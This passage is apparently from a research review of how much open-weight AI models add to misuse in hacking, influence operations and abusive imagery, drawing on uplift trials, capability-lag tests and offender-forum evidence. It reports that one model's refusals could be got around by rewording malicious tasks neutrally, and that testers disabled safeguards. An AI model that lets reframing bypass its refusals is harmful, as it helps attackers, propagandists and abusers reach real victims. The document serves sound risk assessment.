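Meta also tested whether versions of Llama 3 without safety training could carry out spear-phishing, in which an attacker tailors messages to one person to trick them into, say, opening a malicious file. Another language model played the victim, with an invented job, interests and background.

Four people rated ten conversations from each attacking model on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The closed model GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62, and the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. A language model also graded 250 conversations from each attacking model and rated GPT-4 Turbo and the open-weight Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than Llama 3 405B.

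By mid-2024, one open-weight model was close to a leading closed model at this task, and Llama 3 added little to what a phisher could already download. The test did not measure uplift over working without AI, because it included no messages written by people. The tricks that work on language models may also differ from those that work on people.

### People with chatbots in 2025

RAND ran a larger trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted simulated multi-step attacks. Half could use leading closed models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI.

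AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical skill. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so the trial could not have detected a modest benefit on those attacks.

An 18-point gain would be important if real, but the trial is too small to measure it precisely. If half the participants were novices and about half of them succeeded, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way.

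AI helped novices most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, without making them much better at every later step. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either, and the comparison leaves out everyone who failed.

The models refused at least one request from half of their users. Of those users, 40% needed three or more follow-up messages. A modified open model of equal ability would have spared them the refusals and follow-ups. But AISI's internal tests found that open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were about 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, so people using an open-weight model would have had fewer refusals but a less capable model.

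### People with agents in 2026

Some of the same researchers later gave RAND's challenges to an agent, a model that can run commands and act on the results. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with closed Claude models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their prompts and intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

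With an agent like this, a person's chance of success depends mainly on the agent, while the chance without the model is still close to zero for the harder attacks, as RAND found in its control group. On those practice targets, uplift seems to have gone from undetectable to very large in less than a year. But the researchers ran the agent themselves, so the study did not test whether novices could install and use it.

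They also did not test an open-weight model. The result probably applies to open-weight models released soon afterward, because AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

Skilled people may gain more from agents than novices do. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a three-day hacking competition with 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not. The teams with agents completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall. Among elite teams, the ratio was as high as 4.1, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Agents were not randomly assigned, so the elite teams that used them may already have been better.

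*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller but better controlled study from November 2026, found large gains. It recruited 40 people and paired those with similar experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. In each pair, one person, chosen at random, used Claude Code running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and the other worked without any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network. Security experts checked what each person found and gave more points for more serious weaknesses.

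| Result | With the model | Without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Average number of high-severity or critical findings | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| People who found a weakness on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The person with the model did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. If the model had no effect, each pair would be like a coin toss, and a result at least this lopsided would happen about once in 2,500 trials. But the highest individual score came from someone working without the model.

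This trial had a better chance of finding uplift than Meta's. The model was two years newer and could act as an agent, and participants had eight hours instead of one. Participants also got credit for partial progress, whereas RAND's main result counted only completed attacks.

Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash partly because it would help with authorized testing without frequent safety interruptions. DeepSeek has published the weights of a related model, V4 Pro. If V4.1-Flash's weights are also public, the trial is good evidence that an open-weight model can give people substantial help with hacking. The trial would still not show how much publishing the weights added, because no group used a closed model with its safeguards on.

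The researchers also let the agent attack the network alone. It scored 76, more than the average person using it, but never got into the internal network, so people were still contributing something this model lacked.

### How AISI measures the gap

In 2024, Wan and colleagues tested whether the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3 could hack a Windows server with known vulnerabilities on their own. Every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed over 85 runs. Models have improved so much since then that researchers now mostly measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

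AISI uses two types of test. The first is the narrow task, which measures one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or solving a cryptography problem. AISI's July 2026 comparison used 70 of these. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest usually require more than ten years of experience.

A cyber range is a simulated network that the attacker must break into step by step. The model has to plan, keep track of what it has found and recover from mistakes. In a range called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to part of a small company's network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

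Capability lag is the number of months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed models on the same tests. To estimate it, AISI finds a leading closed model that performed about as well as the open-weight one and counts the months between their release dates. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 was 4 months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5:

| Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Cost per narrow task, open and closed | Cost of a full-length range run, open and closed |
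|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

GLM-5.2 did less well on The Last Ones, where it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier. AISI therefore estimates the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 7 months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

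The cost figures for narrow tasks cover only tasks that both models in the pair always solved, so they provide no information about harder tasks. The cost figures for ranges are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Still, someone could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus. All of these are advertised prices for using a model through its developer's service, and running a private copy could cost much more.

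CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, independently concluded that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6. In one of its tests, ExploitBench, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The model must then write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

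GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests for hacking help, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which were not worded maliciously. Its refusals therefore depended largely on how someone presented the work, even with unaltered weights.

### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 gap

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. The two government institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that it had improved on GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models:

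| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Most capable US models, average | 76% | 28.5 |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on ExploitBench as 76.2%, without naming the models. The gap was even wider for the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

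However, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. Its one success shows that Kimi K3 could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network once it had a way in, but not how reliably it could do so. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

A low success rate may not matter much to an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would work best against a victim who did not notice the first failures, or against many victims with similar weaknesses.

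The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that Kimi K3 might be worse at exploits than at other tasks because of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would see few examples of that work. If this is right, a closed model's safeguards can slow its open-weight competitors as well as its own users. But this is only a hypothesis, and Moonshot's next model narrowed at least part of the gap within months.

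### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a better defended network

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three new ranges (simulated networks) as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, even though Moonshot had reduced Kimi's hacking ability. In July, AISI had been unsure whether open-weight models would match the jumps that closed models had made that spring, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had now done so, at least on simulated networks.

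Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the number of complete attacks on each range:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network with antivirus software, starting from inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: a similar network with tighter controls, starting from outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
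| Zero Energy: a well-secured network with no planted route in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With so few attempts, a difference of one success is not meaningful. Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi as released. Kimi refused none of the tasks, so an attacker would not have needed a modified version.

The model came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag had stayed about the same. It is slightly longer if counted from when people could download the weights. Moonshot puts K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, AsiaOne reported, so running a private copy would take far more computing power than most individuals have. Many users would have to go through a hosting company, which could monitor them.

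Newer closed models were already much further ahead. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the network that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed to break into. AISI spent five months building the network with a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took longer and cost more. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

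AISI had switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards, and an error in setting up the range gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, finding routes nobody had planted was a clear advance over completing The Last Ones. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match the best current closed models during 2027.

### What a lag in months measures

Capability lag, or how long closed models keep a lead, is separate from uplift over a search engine, and either can be large while the other is small. In 2024, Llama 3 405B did 22% better than GPT-4 Turbo on a set of small exploit challenges, but it gave people no significant advantage over a search engine in Meta's trial.

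The opposite can happen too. Suppose novices succeed at an attack 5% of the time with the internet alone, 50% with the best open-weight model and 90% with the best closed model with its safeguards off. The open-weight model would give an uplift of 45 percentage points over the internet alone, even though it might be a year behind the closed model.

Researchers need more than test scores to estimate that uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes one approach. It first uses past cases and reports on known attackers to estimate how attacks would go with little or no AI. Security experts then judge how much a model with a given test score would change each part of that estimate. This is a reasonable way to get from test scores to uplift, but the result depends heavily on the experts' judgment because few trials have measured how much models help people.

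The lag is more useful for comparing open-weight models with closed ones, but AISI and CAISI usually measure it with the closed models' filters disabled, to find out what the models can do. The public has to use those models with the filters on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If safeguards like these hold up against real attackers, an open-weight model could be six months behind in ability and still be the best hacking tool that most criminals can get.

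A month of lag also means a bigger gap in ability when models are improving faster. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model with a lead of 4 to 7 months can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as an open-weight model can. If doubling took half the time, the same lead would mean tasks roughly 3 to 8 times as long. The newest closed models have outpaced the earlier trend, so open-weight models could stay the same number of months behind while the gap in ability grows.

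The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. In CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the open-weight gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the closed Claude Opus 4 on a set of hacking puzzles called Cybench (49.5% to 46.9%), but much lower on CVE-Bench, another hacking test (42.2% to 66.7%). AISI's July estimate is more reliable because it used many tasks, but the December comparison with Mythos 5 covered only three ranges and did not test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest.

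### What practice networks leave out

The ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. The Last Ones has no security staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a way through. The newer ranges have stronger protections, such as antivirus software, but still nobody responds to attacks. A model can therefore succeed on a range after hundreds of clumsy attempts, when a real security team might have shut it out after the first few.

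AI models seem to be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at other skills. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 85%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's results on Zero Energy, because the two organizations may have used different standards for a secure system, and the models on Zero Energy had some unintended help.

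These omissions probably make ranges a poor guide to attacks on a well-staffed bank, but they matter less for small organizations with no one watching their networks. Criminals can also look for the weakest of thousands of targets, while a tested model has to attack the one it is given. Sperisen and colleagues think unskilled people may soon be able to exploit many systems that lack security updates, if they can't already.

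Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, although this would make the tests more expensive and the results would depend on the defenders' skill. It would also provide evidence of how much AI helps the people protecting a network, which tests of attackers alone cannot provide. Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have time to use the better closed models to find and fix flaws, but the tests so far have not measured how many organizations do so.

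## Influence operations: cost and persuasion

Influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert attempts to change what people believe, are harder to evaluate than attacks on a practice network because even the people running one often can't tell whether it changed anyone's mind. Researchers have mostly asked two narrower questions: whether language models make propaganda cheaper to write, and whether they make it more persuasive. A model could cut the cost of a post without making it more convincing.

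### What a usable post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing social media posts for propaganda. Either people write every post, or a model writes them and people check them. Some of the model's posts will be off topic or badly written, and the operation pays for those too, so its costs depend on how many posts it can use:

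Cost per usable post = (generation + human review) ÷ share of posts that are usable

Suppose writing a post by hand costs $1.00, while generating and reviewing one costs $0.20. If 25% of the model's posts are usable, the operation has to generate and review four on average to get a usable one, which costs $0.80. If 80% are usable, the cost falls to $0.25. If fewer than 20% are usable, writing by hand is cheaper.

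Musser estimated real costs from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations. Workers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost about 44 cents on average. Musser assumed that a person could generate and check posts with a model 2 to 10 times as fast as they could write them. On average, a model began to save money once about 25% of its posts were usable (95% interval 12% to 51%). If 75% were usable, an operation that published 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs. That volume is realistic for a government, since Twitter's data on fake activity between 2018 and 2021 suggests that operations linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each exceeded it.

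These estimates are rough. The $3 million saving has a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million, and the assumption about review speed is based on programmers using coding assistants. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the price of AI. Even in 2023, generating a post cost at most about 2.4 cents, and most of the remaining expense was the reviewer's time. Later price cuts matter less than whether newer models' posts need less checking. Musser thought most operations in 2023 would still want a person to approve each post.

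### Monitoring when an open model is available

An open-weight model and a closed model of equal quality would save a propagandist about the same amount, except that the closed model's provider can look for abuse and shut down accounts. Musser assumed that each shutdown would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative was writing by hand, and 75% of the closed model's posts were usable, the provider would need about a 4% chance of detecting misuse on each post to make the model not worth using.

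An open-weight model gives the propagandist a cheaper alternative to writing by hand. In the invented example, a closed model with 80% usable posts costs $0.25 per usable post, and monitoring can add up to 75 cents before the propagandist goes back to writing by hand. If an open-weight model with 70% usable posts is also available, at about $0.29 per usable post, the propagandist can switch to it and avoid monitoring once monitoring adds more than 4 cents.

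Musser's own estimates show the same pattern. Without an open alternative, perfect monitoring could cost a 10-million-post operation about $3 million, the amount it would have saved by using the model. With an open model that performed 90% as well as the closed one, monitoring could add less than $250,000. Elsewhere the paper gives a maximum of $740,000, still far below $3 million, for a comparison between models with 70% and 75% usable posts. That figure looks too high, because the gap between these models is smaller than in the 90% case, and Musser's formula and average costs give a little under $100,000.

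This is a clear example of how open weights can add to misuse even when the open model is worse. As with other kinds of misuse, the increase depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work. Refusals matter as well as monitoring, because a closed model that often declines to write propaganda produces a smaller share of usable posts.

Publishing weights also saves propagandists from having to train a model. Musser estimated that spending $600 to fine-tune an open model would pay off after about 130,000 posts, compared with using an equally good closed model whose provider had a 0.1% chance of detecting misuse with each post. Training a better model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts. Few governments would have a financial reason to do that, so without published weights most operations would probably have to choose between a monitored model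 and human writers.

Propagandists don't always pick the cheapest option. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because someone had copied its output without reading it. These operators may have cared more about convenience than about avoiding monitoring, although some operations, such as the Russian-linked CopyCop, have since run open models themselves.

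### Propaganda articles and single messages

Cheaper propaganda is less of a concern if it is also less convincing. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, using GPT-3, a closed model from OpenAI. They took six articles from covert campaigns probably backed by Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write three more on each topic. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults read some of the articles and said whether they agreed with the main claims, for example that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. As a control, they also rated claims on topics they had not read about.

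| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| All of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a fluent English speaker improved the prompts | 46.4% |
| The most persuasive of those articles on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points compared with reading nothing. But a propagandist without GPT-3 would have used human-written articles, and compared with those, GPT-3's uplift was about −4 points. With a little human editing or selection, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. The 52.7% result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers used the survey itself to pick the most persuasive articles. The best of three articles will usually score well partly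 by luck, and a propagandist would have to run a similar test to know which one to publish.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger language models are more persuasive. The survey experiment, run in April and May 2024, compared 24 models, most of them open-weight. The 25,982 American participants gave their opinions on one of ten policy issues. Some first read a message by a model or a human researcher, and a control group read none. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points.

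Bigger models were more persuasive, but each doubling in size added only about 0.9 points. The leading closed models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. None of the models significantly outperformed the human writers. The larger models' advantage seemed to come mainly from writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Once the researchers accounted for these factors, size no longer made a significant difference.

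A competent open-weight model is probably good enough for short political messages, even if it isn't among the best. In Musser's model, monitoring could then raise costs only slightly, because the open and closed models would produce similar shares of usable posts. The experiment didn't test imitating the slang and habits of a particular online group, which may be harder than writing a clear policy argument.

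### Conversations and training for persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 open-weight and closed models. Each model tried to persuade its user on one of 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o, a closed model, shifted opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. About 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later.

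The researchers also tried to make two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, more persuasive. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. Another method worked better. The model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the 8B model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with GPT-4o as of August 2024. AISI, whose researchers helped run the study, describes this in *How do AI models persuade?* as evidence that training can matter more than size.

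This result is good evidence that a small open model can be as persuasive as a much larger closed one, but it doesn't show that access to the weights made this possible. The second model, which chose among the small model's replies, was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service, using more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured changes of opinion. Few propagandists have data like that. The method also works on closed models because it only requires choosing among their replies, though it increased their persuasiveness by just 0.6 points on average. Open weights add the ability to do all this without a provider watching or refusing, provided the propagandist can also train an open model to choose the replies.

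The method that made the Llama models more persuasive also made them slightly less accurate. In general, models persuaded more people when their replies contained many factual claims, and the most persuasive versions tended to get more of those claims wrong. Personalizing the arguments to the user added less than half a point on average, which suggests that the common fear of propaganda tailored to each voter may be overstated.

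That study did not compare AI with human campaigners. In other research, whether AI is more persuasive than people seems to depend on when the tests took place. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference between models and people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that two closed Claude models were about as persuasive as real campaign videos.

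Newer closed models did better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven of them on 19,145 people in the second half of 2025. Conversations with the models raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The models also seemed to beat a video arguing against a higher minimum wage, but that video's result came from the earlier study. Part of the advantage could be that a conversation takes more time and attention than a video of a minute or less.

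Despite their safeguards, the closed models argued the assigned side in every conversation except one. A propagandist would not have needed a modified open model for ordinary policy arguments like these. The closed models might have refused more often if asked for invented scandals or hateful material, but the study didn't test either.

### Tests of open models

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with a modified open model. In it, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and Puerto Rico. One group read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and the other three read texts by different versions of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. The models adapted all but the neutral texts to the reader's background and values.

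A version of Llama that the researchers had trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes more than an earlier version trained only on conspiracy websites, by a modest 0.30 standard deviations. It also changed attitudes about three times as much as GPT-4 or the neutral texts did. Surprisingly, GPT-4 did no better than the neutral texts.

These results suggest that someone with a small open model can make it more persuasive without using a large closed model. But the study was much smaller than the British one, in which a similar kind of training made no significant difference. GPT-4's poor performance is also hard to reconcile with earlier experiments, including the one in which messages from GPT-4 Turbo clearly changed opinions. The instructions or the texts may have put it at a disadvantage. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plan in advance, though they say they settled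 it before collecting data. They also compared Llama with a closed model from 2023, so the experiment provides little evidence about the gap between open and closed models in 2026.

Research from Shanghai AI Laboratory gives mixed evidence on that gap. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), three open-weight models (two Qwen and one DeepSeek) ranked among the most persuasive, along with the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the "voter" they had to persuade was another AI model, which may not respond as people do. The February 2026 edition describes tests with people, in which more capable models were more persuasive. If that holds for conversations generally, closed models may keep an advantage in conversation that they lack in short messages.

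### A propaganda site before and after AI

Experiments can't show how a working propaganda operation uses a model. The clearest evidence of this comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Around September 20, 2023, its operators began using OpenAI's GPT-3, a closed model, to rewrite articles from other sites. Researchers know this because parts of their instructions to the model accidentally appeared in published articles. One article ended with a note that its tone was critical of US support for the war in Ukraine.

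*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 22,889 articles from the months before and after the site began using AI. With AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period without AI, and covered a wider range of topics. To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible.

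The researchers acknowledge that other things may have changed at the same time. The site's publishing had slowed sharply in the two months before it adopted AI, which could mean that its operators were reorganizing or about to spend more money. War also broke out between Israel and Hamas in October 2023, which gave every news site more to publish. These explanations can't be separated from the effect of AI using data from one site with no comparison group.

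The site's earlier methods also complicate the comparison with Musser's model. Before it used AI, DC Weekly copied almost all its articles from sites such as RT and The Gateway Pundit and replaced the outlet's name with its own, so its text was already nearly free. GPT-3 let it rewrite mainstream stories, including many from Fox News, with the slant it wanted, and translate articles from Russian state media. This helped the site vary and disguise its content as much as it lowered costs. Since GPT-3 was closed, the case is evidence that language models can help propagandists, but not that propagandists needed open weights.

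### Distribution and attention

Propagandists also have to get people to read what they write. Musser's estimates leave out the cost of doing this, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts is often more expensive than writing the posts. Suppose an operation spends $20 of every $100 on writing and $80 on accounts and promotion. A model that cut its writing costs by 70% would save it only $14 of every $100.

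Persuasion experiments also leave out the step of reaching an audience, because researchers pay people to read an article or talk to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this by estimating the cost of reaching voters. They put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But a campaign can easily buy more advertising, while nobody had a reliable way to get huge numbers of voters to discuss politics with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies.

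Hackenburg and colleagues also consider attention a critical bottleneck, since the long, fact-filled conversations that persuaded best in their study may be the hardest to start in everyday life. AISI adds that there is little evidence of anyone using conversational AI to maliciously persuade people at scale. This is only mildly reassuring about open models, because misuse of a private copy rarely comes to light.

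Distribution may not always be such a strong limit. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated DC Weekly's false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. This shows that an operation can reach a large audience, but not that AI helped it do so. The operators had carefully crafted their main false stories, and the rewritten news probably served mostly to make the site look genuine.

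Better text can also make distribution cheaper. Fake accounts are easy to spot when they all post the same wording, but a model can express one message in thousands of ways. If platforms take longer to find the accounts, the operation has to replace fewer of them. Repetition may also be persuasive on its own. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* cites the well-established "illusory truth effect", in which people become more likely to believe a claim after seeing it several times. Most persuasion experiments test a single article or conversation, so they would not measure any benefit from volume.

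The main chatbots had an estimated 121 million daily users in March 2025. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who gained control of an AI system that people already trusted for political information could use it for mass persuasion. An open-weight model would make such a service cheaper to build, but the service's owner would still have to attract users away from well-known competitors.

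If distribution remains the main limit on influence operations, Kapoor and colleagues' case for strengthening later defenses applies well, and finding and removing fake accounts is probably more useful than restricting models. Removing accounts does less against websites that people visit directly. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, its operators quickly set up more sites like it.

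## Abusive imagery: where uplift was clear

A fake sexual image can do serious harm even if it circulates only within one school. An image generator also produces the harmful material itself, whereas a text model usually gives advice that someone still has to act on. Even Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk as considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

Nobody has run an uplift trial on abusive imagery, because participants would have to make it. Making child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in the UK and many other countries. Researchers have instead counted the images they could find, read what offenders tell each other about their tools, and counted the downloadable models made to depict particular people. Judging uplift from this evidence also requires knowing what people could make before open-weight models were available.

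### Fake sexual images before 2022

People used Photoshop to fake sexual images long before AI image generators existed, as Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) note in *Deepfakes on Demand*. Each picture took time and some skill. Face-swapping software then automated part of the work. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos (realistic fakes of identifiable people) online, 96% of them pornographic. The total had almost doubled in about seven months.

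In June 2019 an anonymous developer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. The developer withdrew it within days after press coverage, but copies kept circulating. DeepNude relied on image software that university researchers had published openly, so open release contributed to this kind of abuse before people could download a general image generator.

The baseline was therefore well above zero and rising quickly. Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that sexually explicit deepfake images increased by 87% from 2022 to 2023, as open image generators were spreading. But Deeptrace had already measured growth at least that fast for videos in 2019, so the later increase is weak evidence that open models were the cause.

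The stronger argument is that Stable Diffusion let ordinary people make more than earlier tools did. This open-weight model, which Stability AI released in 2022, creates a new picture from a written description. DeepNude could change a photo in only one way, and someone using Photoshop had to start again for each image. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) calls the arrival of open image models a "significant step-change" because people could misuse them with or without technical expertise.

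### What offenders used in 2023

Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) gave the first detailed warning in June 2023 in *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation. They reported that enthusiasts had been improving open models to make more realistic adult pornography, and that offenders were using the same models and techniques to make CSAM. The researchers predicted that images indistinguishable from photographs would be common very soon.

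A count published that October suggests they were right. For *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified every AI-generated image that users had posted on one dark web forum during September. The IWF is a British nonprofit that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, and it has legal permission to view the material.

Of the 20,254 images, the IWF set aside 9,146 that showed no children or were clearly legal, and 12 analysts assessed the other 11,108. They judged that 2,978 broke UK law, including 2,562 realistic enough for the law to treat them as photographs. Only about 15% of the full set was therefore criminal, although later writers, including Ó Ciardha and colleagues, cite the figure of 20,000.

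The IWF chose a forum where it expected to find such images, and a few prolific users had posted many of them. In its ordinary work that year, it had confirmed AI-generated CSAM in only 15 reports. The forum count is good evidence that some offenders could make realistic images in large numbers by late 2023, but not of how common this was.

The IWF relied mainly on what forum users said about which models they used, and it had no remit to test the models. Forum users overwhelmingly agreed on running an open image generator on their own computers. The IWF withheld the model's name, but Dan Sexton of the IWF said that offenders had discussed Stable Diffusion, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Stability AI replied that it prohibits such misuse.

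Anonymous statements are imperfect evidence, though people swapping technical advice have little reason to lie to each other about their tools. The files they share are better evidence. One forum had just over 100 posts offering models that users had trained to produce abuse images. Such a file works only with the weights of the model it modifies, so these files show that people were using open models.

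The IWF also considered DALL-E and Midjourney, the leading closed image generators of the time, and judged their safeguards against CSAM highly effective. Forum users complained that online services blocked their requests, and warned each other that using one risked exposure. This is the closest the evidence on imagery comes to a closed-model baseline. The closed models could make pictures at least as good as Stable Diffusion's, but offenders chose the model they could run in private, where no company could filter their requests or see the results. For CSAM in 2023, open weights very probably added a lot to what closed models allowed.

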